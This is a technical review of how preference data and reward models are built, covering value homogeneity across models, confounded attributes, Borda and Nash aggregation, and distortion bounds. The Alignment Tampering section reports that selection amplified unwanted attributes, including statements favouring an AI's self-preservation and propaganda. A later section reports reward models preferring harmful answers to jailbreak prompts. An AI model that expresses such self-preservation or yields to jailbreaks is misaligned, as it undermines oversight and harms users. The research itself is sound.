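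In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the answers people choose with the answers models offer. The team, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and picked a favourite from four answers. One was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

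Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey:

- Secular-rational values emphasise reason and social change, while traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority.
- Self-expression values emphasise individual autonomy and diversity, while survival values emphasise economic and physical security.

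The researchers scored each choice 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional or survival one, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. In every country, most people scored near the middle, but a substantial number were clearly on each side. The five countries looked similar, so people differed mainly within countries.

The team then gave the same prompts to 21 commercial and open models and had GPT-4o compare their answers with the balanced ones. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the people had preference scores on both dimensions that were at least as high as the lowest model score on each. The tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, while some models shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

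The main analysis leaves out cases where participants chose the ordinary Llama answer, because that answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values and so gave those values an extra place among the options. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The scores therefore describe only what people chose when they turned the ordinary answer down, so the 41% figure does not mean that the other 59% disliked the models' ordinary answers.

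Each person's score is also based on few choices. If the two dimensions were equally common, an American participant saw about seven prompts on each and chose something other than the Llama answer on about three. If someone picked at random among the three selected answers, their average would have a standard error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the spread between people is probably sampling error. These reservations concern the size of the mismatch and don't change the finding that 21 models from different developers gave answers with very similar values.

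### Negatively correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested how this similarity affects a dataset by drawing sets of four independent answers and checking which values appeared at least once. On average across models, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily produce more varied values.

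Drawing more answers is an inefficient remedy. If each answer independently has a 4% chance of being traditional, the chance that at least one of four answers is traditional is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Raising that chance to 60% would take 23 answers per prompt, and even more if the model's traditional answers were concentrated on a few prompts.

The researchers instead used negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. They prompted a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and specified a marker to separate the answers. Because the model writes all four in one text, it can make each answer differ from those before it. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither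 value.

In one example, a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat. Four independent answers from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and asked some version of the same question. With negatively correlated sampling, one answer welcomed the chat as a break, another offered to talk through the task, a third suggested starting work for five minutes, and a fourth remarked that life isn't all about productivity. An annotator who sees the second set can express a preference that the first set didn't allow.

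#### Training on both kinds of answer

The team next tested whether models could learn a preference from each kind of set. They took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the candidate answers: independent answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o simulated an annotator who always prefers the answer that best expresses one particular value.

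They then tried four training methods on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The simplest, prompt steering, put ten examples of preferred answers into the model's instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. The other two were DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. GPT-4o compared each trained model with the original on 608 other prompts. A win rate near 50% means training hardly moved the model towards the value.

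The results for DPO on the smaller model are typical of the fine-tuning methods:

| Value that GPT-4o preferred | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all four methods fail to learn these preferences from independently sampled answers. The win rate stayed close to 50% in most of their tests, but there was some learning, and GRPO reached 65% for survival values with the 21-model answers. Using many models instead of one helped a little in some cases, but much less than asking one model for varied answers.

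Models learned even the values they already expressed more easily from sets of varied answers. If all four answers are secular-rational, a preference for secular-rational answers doesn't help an annotator choose between them. GPT-4o could declare a tie, and the team then picked a winner arbitrarily, so many of the recorded choices between similar answers were nearly random.

Negatively correlated sampling didn't help in every test. When prompts steered the smaller model towards survival values, its win rate was 43% with negatively correlated answers and 49% with the 21-model answers. The GRPO comparison is uneven because the optimisation strength η sometimes differed between methods. For the smaller model and survival values, the team used an η of 2.5 with independent answers and 10 with negatively correlated ones. They limited η because stronger training on independent answers could make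 a model collapse into refusals or answer "no" to almost everything. The DPO results are better evidence, since the team used the same η for nearly all of them.

A more basic limit is that GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models. It agreed with the researchers' labels 86% of the time on the secular-traditional dimension and 78% on the other. Using the same judge throughout is a fair way to test whether a model can learn a consistent preference, but it doesn't show that people would find the resulting models better. The two value dimensions are also very broad, so the failure to learn them with independent sampling is good evidence that this method misses important differences. Success with negatively correlated sampling doesn't establish that it captures other kinds of preference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is stronger evidence than the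 success.

They then used the method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Movva and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that project, compared its answers with those in PRISM. They used software to find recurring differences between paired answers and had a language model describe each one. Paired answers in PRISM often differed in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the subject at all. Those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. Participants in both projects received the same instruction to talk about their values, so this contrast probably comes mainly from how the answers were generated.

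### When an attribute accompanies quality

Varied answers can still be hard to interpret. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that an answer emphasising environmental sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to win, after allowing for length. Annotators were apparently rejecting answers that missed the point, rather than expressing hostility to environmentalism. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt, and most annotators who gave a political position placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on their choices could nonetheless learn to penalise sustainability, even when someone asks for an eco-friendly holiday. The request for diverse values may itself have created the problem, by leading the model that generated the answers to add a theme nobody had asked for.

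Confounding can make annotators appear to prefer a format they don't care about. Suppose annotators care only about accuracy and always choose the more accurate answer. The model that writes the candidates uses bullet points in 70% of its accurate answers and 30% of its inaccurate ones. In a pair with one answer of each kind, only the accurate answer has bullets 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, and only the inaccurate answer has them 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Among the pairs that differ in format, annotators therefore choose the bulleted answer 49 / (49 + 9) = 84% of the time.

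A reward model that couldn't detect accuracy at all would fit these choices by giving bullets a bonus of log(49/9), or about 1.7 points. One that measured accuracy perfectly would give bullets no bonus, because accuracy would explain every choice. A real reward model detects some errors and misses others, so it is likely to give bullets part of the bonus. Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't solve this if the reward model still misses the same errors.

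Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the problem in terms of causal inference. To separate the effects of two attributes, a dataset needs enough examples of every combination, including accurate prose and inaccurate bulleted lists. They tested what happens when some combinations are rare, using UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the better answer by a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. They then trained reward models, without showing them the scores, on subsets that varied in how strongly the two scores were correlated.

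| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new pairs with the same correlation | Accuracy on pairs with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column shows the accuracy a developer would normally measure on part of a dataset set aside for testing. It falls by less than two points, while accuracy on pairs that break the correlation falls by almost seven, so an ordinary test can miss most of the damage. The third row is close to a natural case, since the correlation between the two scores in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63. Part of the gap has another cause, because accuracy was lower on the negatively correlated pairs even when the training scores were uncorrelated.

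Preference data can also confound the type of prompt with the standard used to judge the answers. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, workers judged helpfulness on one set of prompts and harmlessness on another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version with synthetic labels that applied each standard to both sets. When they trained reward models only on the original pairings of prompts and standards, all three types they tested were just under 55% accurate on the swapped pairings. Accuracy improved as they mixed prompts and standards in the training data. A developer who wants one standard to apply everywhere therefore needs to collect judgements by that standard on every type of prompt.

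Many associations in datasets of real choices could reflect either preferences or confounds. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that longer answers tended to win in all three collections, with a strength of 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in Arena data. Annotators may like length, or longer answers may contain more of what they need. In Anthropic's data, Movva and colleagues found that answers expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question were 14 points less likely to win. Annotators may have objected to the missing help rather than the uncertainty, but a model could still learn to sound confident.

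Asking people what they value is not enough to show what influences their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants had said mattered to them with their ratings of 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not asked about, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as were measures of the attributes it had asked about. The reasons people gave for their choices corresponded more to the attributes they perceived than to these measurable features. An annotator may sincerely report choosing the more helpful answer even though its length influenced how helpful it seemed.

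### An experiment with a built-in correlation

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested how far confounding can carry an unwanted attribute through training. They built a model whose better answers tended to include an irrelevant attribute, which in the main experiment was the word "AI". The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers then paired the highest-ranked answer to each prompt with the lowest-ranked and trained a reward model on the pairs.

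The word appeared only in the chosen answer in 41% of the pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.1%. But when GPT-4.1 compared answers with similar content, it preferred the version without the word 79% of the time. The reward model trained on its rankings still gave the version with the word a higher score in 77% of such pairs, because the word was confounded with other attributes that GPT-4.1 preferred.

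People's choices showed the same pattern. Twenty workers on Prolific picked the best and worst answers to about 1,000 prompts. The word appeared in the best answer but not the worst in 36% of cases, and the reverse was true in 1.3%. Better annotators would not have prevented this, since the workers were right to prefer the better answers.

To check that the correlation was responsible, the researchers varied its strength and used best-of-16 selection:

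| Relation between attribute and quality | Share of answers with the attribute, one answer drawn | Share under best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Low | No increase |
| Weak | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Strong | 45.4% | 97.2% |

In the weak case, answers with the attribute were only slightly better, but the share of answers with it still tripled. A ranking records which answer won, but not by how much, so a small advantage that recurs in many pairs can look like a strong preference. The weak and strong cases began at different rates, so their final percentages are not directly comparable. The odds of an answer having the attribute increased about 4-fold in the weak case and about 42-fold in the strong one.

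The team repeated the main experiment with nine other attributes, including brand promotion, political propaganda and statements favouring the AI's self-preservation. Best-of-N selection increased all nine.

Selection can amplify an attribute even when the reward model doesn't favour it. Hahm and colleagues tested four independently developed reward models, all of which preferred answers without the word when the content was similar. The share of selected answers containing the word still rose as the models chose from more candidates, because the better candidates usually contained it. Replacing a biased reward model doesn't help if the better answers available to the new one still tend to have the attribute.

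The researchers also tested whether the biased data affected ordinary models that lacked the correlation, by training reward models on the data and using them in reinforcement learning. The share of answers with the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. Both rises were much smaller than in the specially built model. If the team used its usual 500 test prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the Llama result is weak evidence by itself. The Qwen result is clearer, and it matters for developers who train on preference data collected from someone else's model.

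The team mixed pairs in which only the chosen answer had the attribute into Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. When these pairs made up 5% of the total, best-of-N selection amplified the attribute about as much as with the original biased dataset. This was probably because few of the remaining pairs differed in the attribute, so little in the data contradicted the added pairs. A reward model learns about an attribute mainly from pairs that differ in it, so a small share of such pairs can bias the model if nearly all of them favor the same side.

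All of this depends on a correlation that the researchers built into the experiment. Hahm and colleagues say that whether the same process emerges in standard training "remains an open question". There are hints that related correlations occur naturally, such as the one in UltraFeedback and an earlier finding that reward models trained on truthfulness data can show a political bias. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism but little evidence of how common it is, and neither example shows how often an unwanted attribute goes with quality as consistently as it did here.

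### Attempts to break the correlation

Hahm and colleagues also tested whether existing methods could remove the attribute while keeping the improvement in quality. One method was to collect new data repeatedly. In each round, they had the best model so far answer 2,560 new prompts, added the ranked answers to the dataset and trained a new reward model. They then used that reward model to train the initial model again.

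In the second and third rounds, the attribute spread about as quickly as before. It spread more slowly in the fourth and much more slowly in the fifth, but by then answer quality was also improving more slowly. Quality means the win rate against the initial model, as judged by GPT-4.1.

The composition of the data explains this trade-off. The models that supplied new answers used the attribute almost every time, so it appeared in both answers of most new pairs. Over five rounds, the share of pairs in which both answers had it rose from 3% to 65%, while the share in which only the chosen answer had it fell from 41% to 17%. The share in which only the rejected answer had it, already small, fell from 0.12% to 0.04%. The new data reduced the proportion of pairs that supported the false preference but added almost none that contradicted it, because the annotator almost never saw a good answer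 without the attribute.

The team also tried three reward models designed to resist misleading patterns. InfoRM is meant to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. WARM averages the weights of several reward models trained with different settings. RRM adds comparisons with answers to other prompts, so an attribute can appear in a losing answer as well as a winning one.

In reinforcement learning, WARM achieved a win rate above 90%, but the attribute spread to all answers. With InfoRM, the attribute reached at most 59% of answers and the win rate 64%. With RRM, the figures were 67% and 70%. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement, so InfoRM and RRM limited the attribute largely by limiting the improvement that training was meant to produce. Under best-of-N, all three methods increased the attribute and the win rate in nearly the same way.

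These results don't rule out a better method, but they suggest why one is hard to design. If nearly all good answers have an attribute and nearly all poor ones lack it, the attribute helps predict which answer people choose. A method that uses only the existing choices has little basis for treating the attribute as irrelevant. Evidence that it is irrelevant has to come from different answers or from someone who already knows which attribute to exclude.

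### What a collector can choose

The first decision is where the answers come from. Sampling them from the model being trained helps because the reward model will later have to score similar answers, but it also brings that model's habits into the data. Adding other models may bring less variety than their number suggests, as the 21 models in PRISM showed, and it can create new confounds. If a stronger model uses more headings than a weaker one, for example, headings will be correlated with quality in comparisons between them.

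People can supply answers too. *CommunityBench* (2026) builds its sets of options from Reddit comments. It favours comments that are close to the request but unlike those already chosen, and rejects any that are too similar. The comments must also vary in popularity and emotional tone. This method can find opinions that a model would seldom write, but only those that Reddit users post.

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) gave language models the survey responses and demographic profiles of 2,000 people, 100 from each of 20 countries. The models then wrote prompts, each with one answer that fits the person's values and one that contrasts with them, which produced about 500,000 pairs. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on these pairs came closer to the cultural profiles of five test countries than versions trained on Community Alignment or steered by prompts, with an error up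 to 27.7% lower than strong alternatives.

Each PLURAL pair is built to contain a contrast in values, but no survey respondent compared the two answers. The method assumes that what people say about values in a survey predicts what they want from an assistant. This assumption may not always hold, since Zhang and colleagues found that the dimensions that separate countries in the World Values Survey did not separate them in choices about everyday prompts. Survey-based pairs may be more reliable for moral dilemmas than for travel plans.

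The next decision is how much the answers should differ, and in what ways. Negatively correlated sampling is cheap enough to try on most prompts. For the opening prompt of each conversation, Community Alignment combined three such answers with one ordinary answer, so annotators could choose the ordinary one if they didn't want the variety. Movva and colleagues suggest examining a sample of the pairs before paying for any judgements. A collector can then check that the intended differences are present and that unusual answers are still relevant. Their software gives only a partial view, since the differences it found captured about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over chance in predicting choices.

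Matched pairs are the most direct protection against confounding. In the bullet-point example, the company could prepare an accurate and an inaccurate answer, each in both bullets and prose. These four versions form six pairs: two that differ only in format, two that differ only in accuracy and two that differ in both. If annotators have no preference about format, they will choose the bulleted answer in about half of the format-only pairs, no matter how often accurate answers have bullets elsewhere in the data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend this kind of controlled variation instead of relying on whatever answers a model produces.

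With matched pairs, someone must suspect an attribute before they can vary it, and the number of versions doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so five attributes require 32 versions. Rewriting can also change more than intended, for example by making an answer shorter when it becomes a list. A realistic plan is to use matched pairs for a few likely attributes and ordinary pairs for the rest. The collector should record which pairs were matched, because the selection of pairs can change the fitted scores when annotators disagree.

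Finally, a developer who trains in several rounds has to decide when to collect fresh answers. As the assistant changes, the old pairs become less representative of the answers it now gives, but fresh answers can have less variety. In PRISM, this happened within single conversations, where participants first compared answers from different models and then saw only candidates from the model they had preferred at the start. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues, variety narrowed across rounds of training. A developer can counter this by including in every new round answers from the reference model, or good answers rewritten without the suspected attribute.

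## Fitting the reward model when people disagree

Reward model training treats every recorded choice as evidence about one set of scores. This works well if annotators share an opinion and occasionally make mistakes. If their opinions differ, the scores are a compromise that depends partly on which answers the annotators compared and how often.

### One score per answer

Suppose an assistant can give three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, and its users rank them in four ways:

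| Share of users | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 50% | A, B, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |
| 5% | A, C, B |
| 5% | C, A, B |

Each user always chooses the answer they rank higher. Across all users, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time.

No set of Bradley-Terry scores reproduces these three figures. For A to beat B 60% of the time, A must score log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 above B. For B to beat C 90% of the time, B must score log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 above C. A then scores about 2.6 above C, so the model predicts that A beats C 93% of the time instead of 55%.

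The fit therefore has to get at least one pair wrong. If the company collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the loss is smallest when B scores 0.22 above A and A scores 0.86 above C:

| Pair | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 45% |
| B beats C | 90% | 75% |
| A beats C | 55% | 70% |

Every prediction is about 15 percentage points off. The first is on the wrong side of 50%, so the reward model scores B above A although most users prefer A. These errors would remain even with unlimited comparison data.

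### The Borda score

B comes first because it wins the largest share of its comparisons. This share is called the Borda score, after the voting rule Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. B's score is (40% + 90%)/2 = 65%, A's is (60% + 55%)/2 = 57.5%, and C's is (45% + 10%)/2 = 27.5%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley-Terry fitting always ranks answers by their Borda scores if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each answer any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the identity behind this result to a 1929 paper on tournament results and give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to any score can reduce it, so each answer's average predicted win rate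 must equal its average actual win rate. For B, the predicted win rates of 55% against A and 75% against C average 65%, as do the actual win rates of 40% and 90%. Since an answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, an answer that wins more comparisons must have a higher score.

It is debatable whether B should win. A beats both other answers head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda rule can pass over such an option. But 40% of users rank A last, and only 10% rank B last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers. They also give the usual criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

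The rule also rewards strategic voting. If 20% of users, who actually rank the answers A, B, C, claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would fall to 55% and A would win.

### How the choice of pairs changes the ranking

Suppose the company instead compares A with B in 80% of cases and uses each of the other pairs in 10%. The fitted reward model now scores A above B by about 0.30, even though users' preferences are the same. Common pairs contribute more to the loss, so the model fits them more closely. It predicts that users choose A over B 57% of the time, close to the actual 60%, but its predictions for the other two pairs are each off by about 20 percentage points.

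Such an imbalance can easily arise by accident. If the company draws both answers at random from a model that writes A and B each eight times as often as C, 80% of the pairs with two different answers will be A against B. Halpern and colleagues give a more general form of the Borda result that covers this case. The fitted model ranks answers by how often each beats a random draw from the pool of candidates, with ties counting as half a win. B does best against C, so it ranks first only if C makes up more than 22% of the pool.

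Near-duplicates can have the same effect. C makes up a third of a pool with one copy of each answer. If the model adds one paraphrase of A and one of B, C's share falls to a fifth and A moves into first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

Real reward models cannot score each answer independently. The same parameters produce every score, so a change that corrects one pair also affects others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple linear reward model can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them, because misranking that pair can lower the overall loss by improving the fit to the rest. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

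### Preferences of different strength

A choice shows which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical assistant for college applicants in the United States. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. The information is very valuable to the minority who qualify.

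Suppose the information leaves 80% of users 0.1 units worse off and the other 20% one unit better off. The average user gains 0.12 units, but even in a perfectly representative sample of these users, an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons and scores 1.39 points lower than one that omits it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such choices, even with unlimited data. However, the fitted order does match average benefit if the differences between people amount to the same kind of random variation for every answer. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide.

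### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback replaces scores with a preference model that takes two answers together and predicts how often people would choose the first. This model can reproduce the 60%, 90% and 55% exactly. The developer then trains the assistant until no alternative assistant would win more than half of the comparisons against it. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium in game theory, because in practice the assistant competes against versions of itself.

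If nothing limits how far the assistant can move from the reference model, it learns to give answer A every time, since A beats both alternatives. This holds however often each pair appears in the data, as long as there are enough comparisons to estimate every win rate. Sometimes no answer beats all the others. If a third of users rank the answers ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, each answer beats one rival and loses to the other. The assistant then gives each answer a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects this solution to the maximal lottery, a voting rule that picks a winner partly by chance.

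The main drawback of Nash learning is that training is harder, because the assistant has to improve against an opponent that is also changing. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a text summarisation experiment in which a model trained with Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. This is modest evidence, since it covers one task and Nash learning directly optimises the win rate used to compare the two models.

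### How much users can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit users could lose when a method learns only from comparisons. In their model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from every answer and chooses A over B with probability

σ(k × (utility of A − utility of B))

The number k describes how reliably people choose the answer that is better for them. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the weight of the KL penalty.) They define a method's distortion as the largest value, over all possible populations, of

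best achievable average utility / average utility from the trained model

The best achievable utility is the most that a developer who knew everyone's utilities could reach under the same limit on distance from the reference model as the method. A distortion of 1 means the method reaches that utility, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half of it.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

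D(k) = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

The proof uses a population in which a small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets a little utility from every answer except the special one. With the right group sizes, preferences split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so the special answer can't be identified from the data.

Gölz and colleagues derived these bounds for unlimited data:

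| Setting | Standard training (RLHF or DPO) | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on moving away from the reference model | At least about k when k is large; at most D(k)² | D(k) |
| Limited movement, both answers drawn independently | Can grow exponentially with k | D(k) |
| Limited movement, correlated pairs | No upper bound | D(k) |

If people choose their least useful answer over their most useful one 1% of the time, k is about 4.6 and D(k) is 2.34. Nash learning then guarantees users at least 43% of the achievable utility. Standard training guarantees at least 18% when there is no limit on how far it can move the model.

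#### Why the limit on movement matters

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers that annotators compare and the answers the assistant can give. Gölz and colleagues' construction has three answers, and it is easiest to follow with k set to 4.6:

| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A is better than B for almost everyone, and its average utility is about five times as high (0.21 against 0.04). A would win 70% of direct comparisons with B. But suppose C is so common in the data that A and B are almost always compared with it. B wins 4.9% of those comparisons and A wins 4.6%, because a small minority strongly prefers B. The reward model therefore scores B above A.

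This would do no harm if the assistant could give answer C, which has the highest score. But if the reference model almost never gives C, the limit on moving away from that model leaves the assistant with only A and B, and it gives B.

With these numbers, C has to be over a hundred times as common in the data as A or B, so the mismatch is extreme. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, shares an author with the original paper. They studied standard training with a cap on the rewards and found that exponential losses require such a mismatch. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to k × B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the data and its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions are the same, standard training comes within a constant factor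 of the best possible guarantee. This is another reason for developers to draw candidate answers from the model they are about to train.

#### Correlated pairs

Pairs are correlated when the choice of the first answer affects the choice of the second. Negatively correlated sampling, which Community Alignment used to remedy missing answers, creates such pairs on purpose. Public leaderboards can create them too. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena ranks models with a Bradley-Terry fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking may depend on which models are paired.

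When pairs are correlated, the link between Bradley-Terry scores and Borda scores no longer holds in general, and the distortion of standard training has no upper bound. This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean developers should avoid varied answers. But developers who use them could refit the reward model with different weights on the pairs and check whether the ranking changes.

#### What the bounds assume

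The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes that everyone has the same k and that utilities are comparable between people. It also assumes that annotators are a random sample of users, so it excludes the recruitment errors that affect real datasets. A bias that all annotators share would count as part of their utility.

A method with a better worst case can still do worse for some populations. In the first example, suppose users get a utility of 1 from their favourite answer, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their last. The average utility is then 0.65 for B and 0.575 for A, so B, the Borda winner, serves users better on average than A, which Nash learning would choose.

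### Majority labels and discarded ties

Some datasets contain several judgements of each pair. Developers often reduce these to a single label for the majority's choice, according to Halpern and colleagues and to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). In the first example, this would record A as beating B, A as beating C and B as beating C, each 100% of the time. The fitted ranking then orders answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. This preprocessing step alone moves A above B and into first place.

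Majority labels also remove the difference between a 55% majority and a 90% majority, because they record both as 100%. No finite gap between the scores is the best fit for 100%, so training keeps pushing the scores apart until it ends or a constraint stops it.

Discarding ties exaggerates preferences in a similar way. Suppose 80% of annotators find two answers equally good, 15% prefer the first and 5% prefer the second. Without the ties, the first answer wins 75% of the time and leads by 1.10 points. If each tie counts as half a win for each answer, the first answer wins 55% of the time and leads by 0.20 points.

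Developers can avoid both problems by training on the share of annotators who chose each answer. These soft labels preserve the size of the majority, but Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by moving the two scores closer together. The model therefore can't distinguish a pair of answers that strongly divides people from a pair where nobody has a preference.

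Accuracy on majority labels is also a poor test of whether a model captures disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared predicting annotators' labels by sampling several answers from a language model with asking the model to state the distribution of labels. Sampling was better for predicting the majority label, while asking for the distribution was better for predicting how annotators would split.

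### Rewards that represent disagreement

#### Distributional rewards

A distributional reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. The simplest version predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. The predicted chance that one answer beats another depends on the difference between their means divided by their combined spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a categorical version, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores.

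They tested both on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, without showing the reward models whether workers had judged a pair for helpfulness or harmlessness. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the answers account for. A low value suggests that the choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who judged or by what standard.

| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
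|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without labels for the standard. But the two columns differ so much that r² is more useful for comparing datasets with the same method than as an absolute measure.

The team then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. For the categorical version, the rate was 32.1% when the team used its average score and 13.4% when they used the 1st percentile of each answer's score distribution. With the 1st percentile, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

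The improvement came from using the pessimistic score. This score suits answers that some people consider helpful and others consider dangerous, but it penalises any answer that divides people. Information about the Pell Grant would still lose, because most users in that example slightly dislike it.

Pairwise choices also do not fully determine such a distribution. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They address this by adding two coarse labels to each answer, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or language-model judges, which could introduce their own biases.

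A mean and a variance describe a single peak, so they cannot represent two opposing camps. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to produce scores from a distribution of any shape. They justify this flexibility partly by citing agreement of only about 63% between annotators on Anthropic's data. The distributions had multiple peaks more often where repeated human judgements showed more disagreement. The developer has to draw several scores for each answer, which takes extra computation. Ordinary preference pairs also contain no scores to learn from, so the team set artificial targets with a fixed gap between chosen and rejected answers.

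Standard RLHF still needs a single reward for each response. A developer who uses a distribution must reduce it to its average, a pessimistic value or some other summary, and that choice again determines whose preferences count for more.

#### Group-wise rewards

Another approach is to give different groups different answers. In the earlier bullet-point example, group X chose bullets 70% of the time and group Y chose prose 80% of the time. Giving everyone prose matches users' choices 55% of the time, while giving each group its favourite format matches them 75% of the time.

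*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to train one assistant that takes a user's groups into account, even when the groups overlap. The method guarantees every group the same distortion bound, D(k), that ordinary Nash learning guarantees only for the population as a whole. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single policy for that group. The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members want similar things.

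They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure utility. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than training an assistant, so the result is better evidence for the theory than for how much a language model would benefit.

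The developer must define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, both in training and when the assistant is in use. The guaranteed precision for a group depends on how many comparisons its own members supply, so if a group makes up 1% of users, the developer needs about 100 times as many comparisons in total to guarantee the same precision for that group as for the whole population. Halpern and colleagues add that adapting an assistant to each individual risks narrowing the information people see and reinforcing their existing views.

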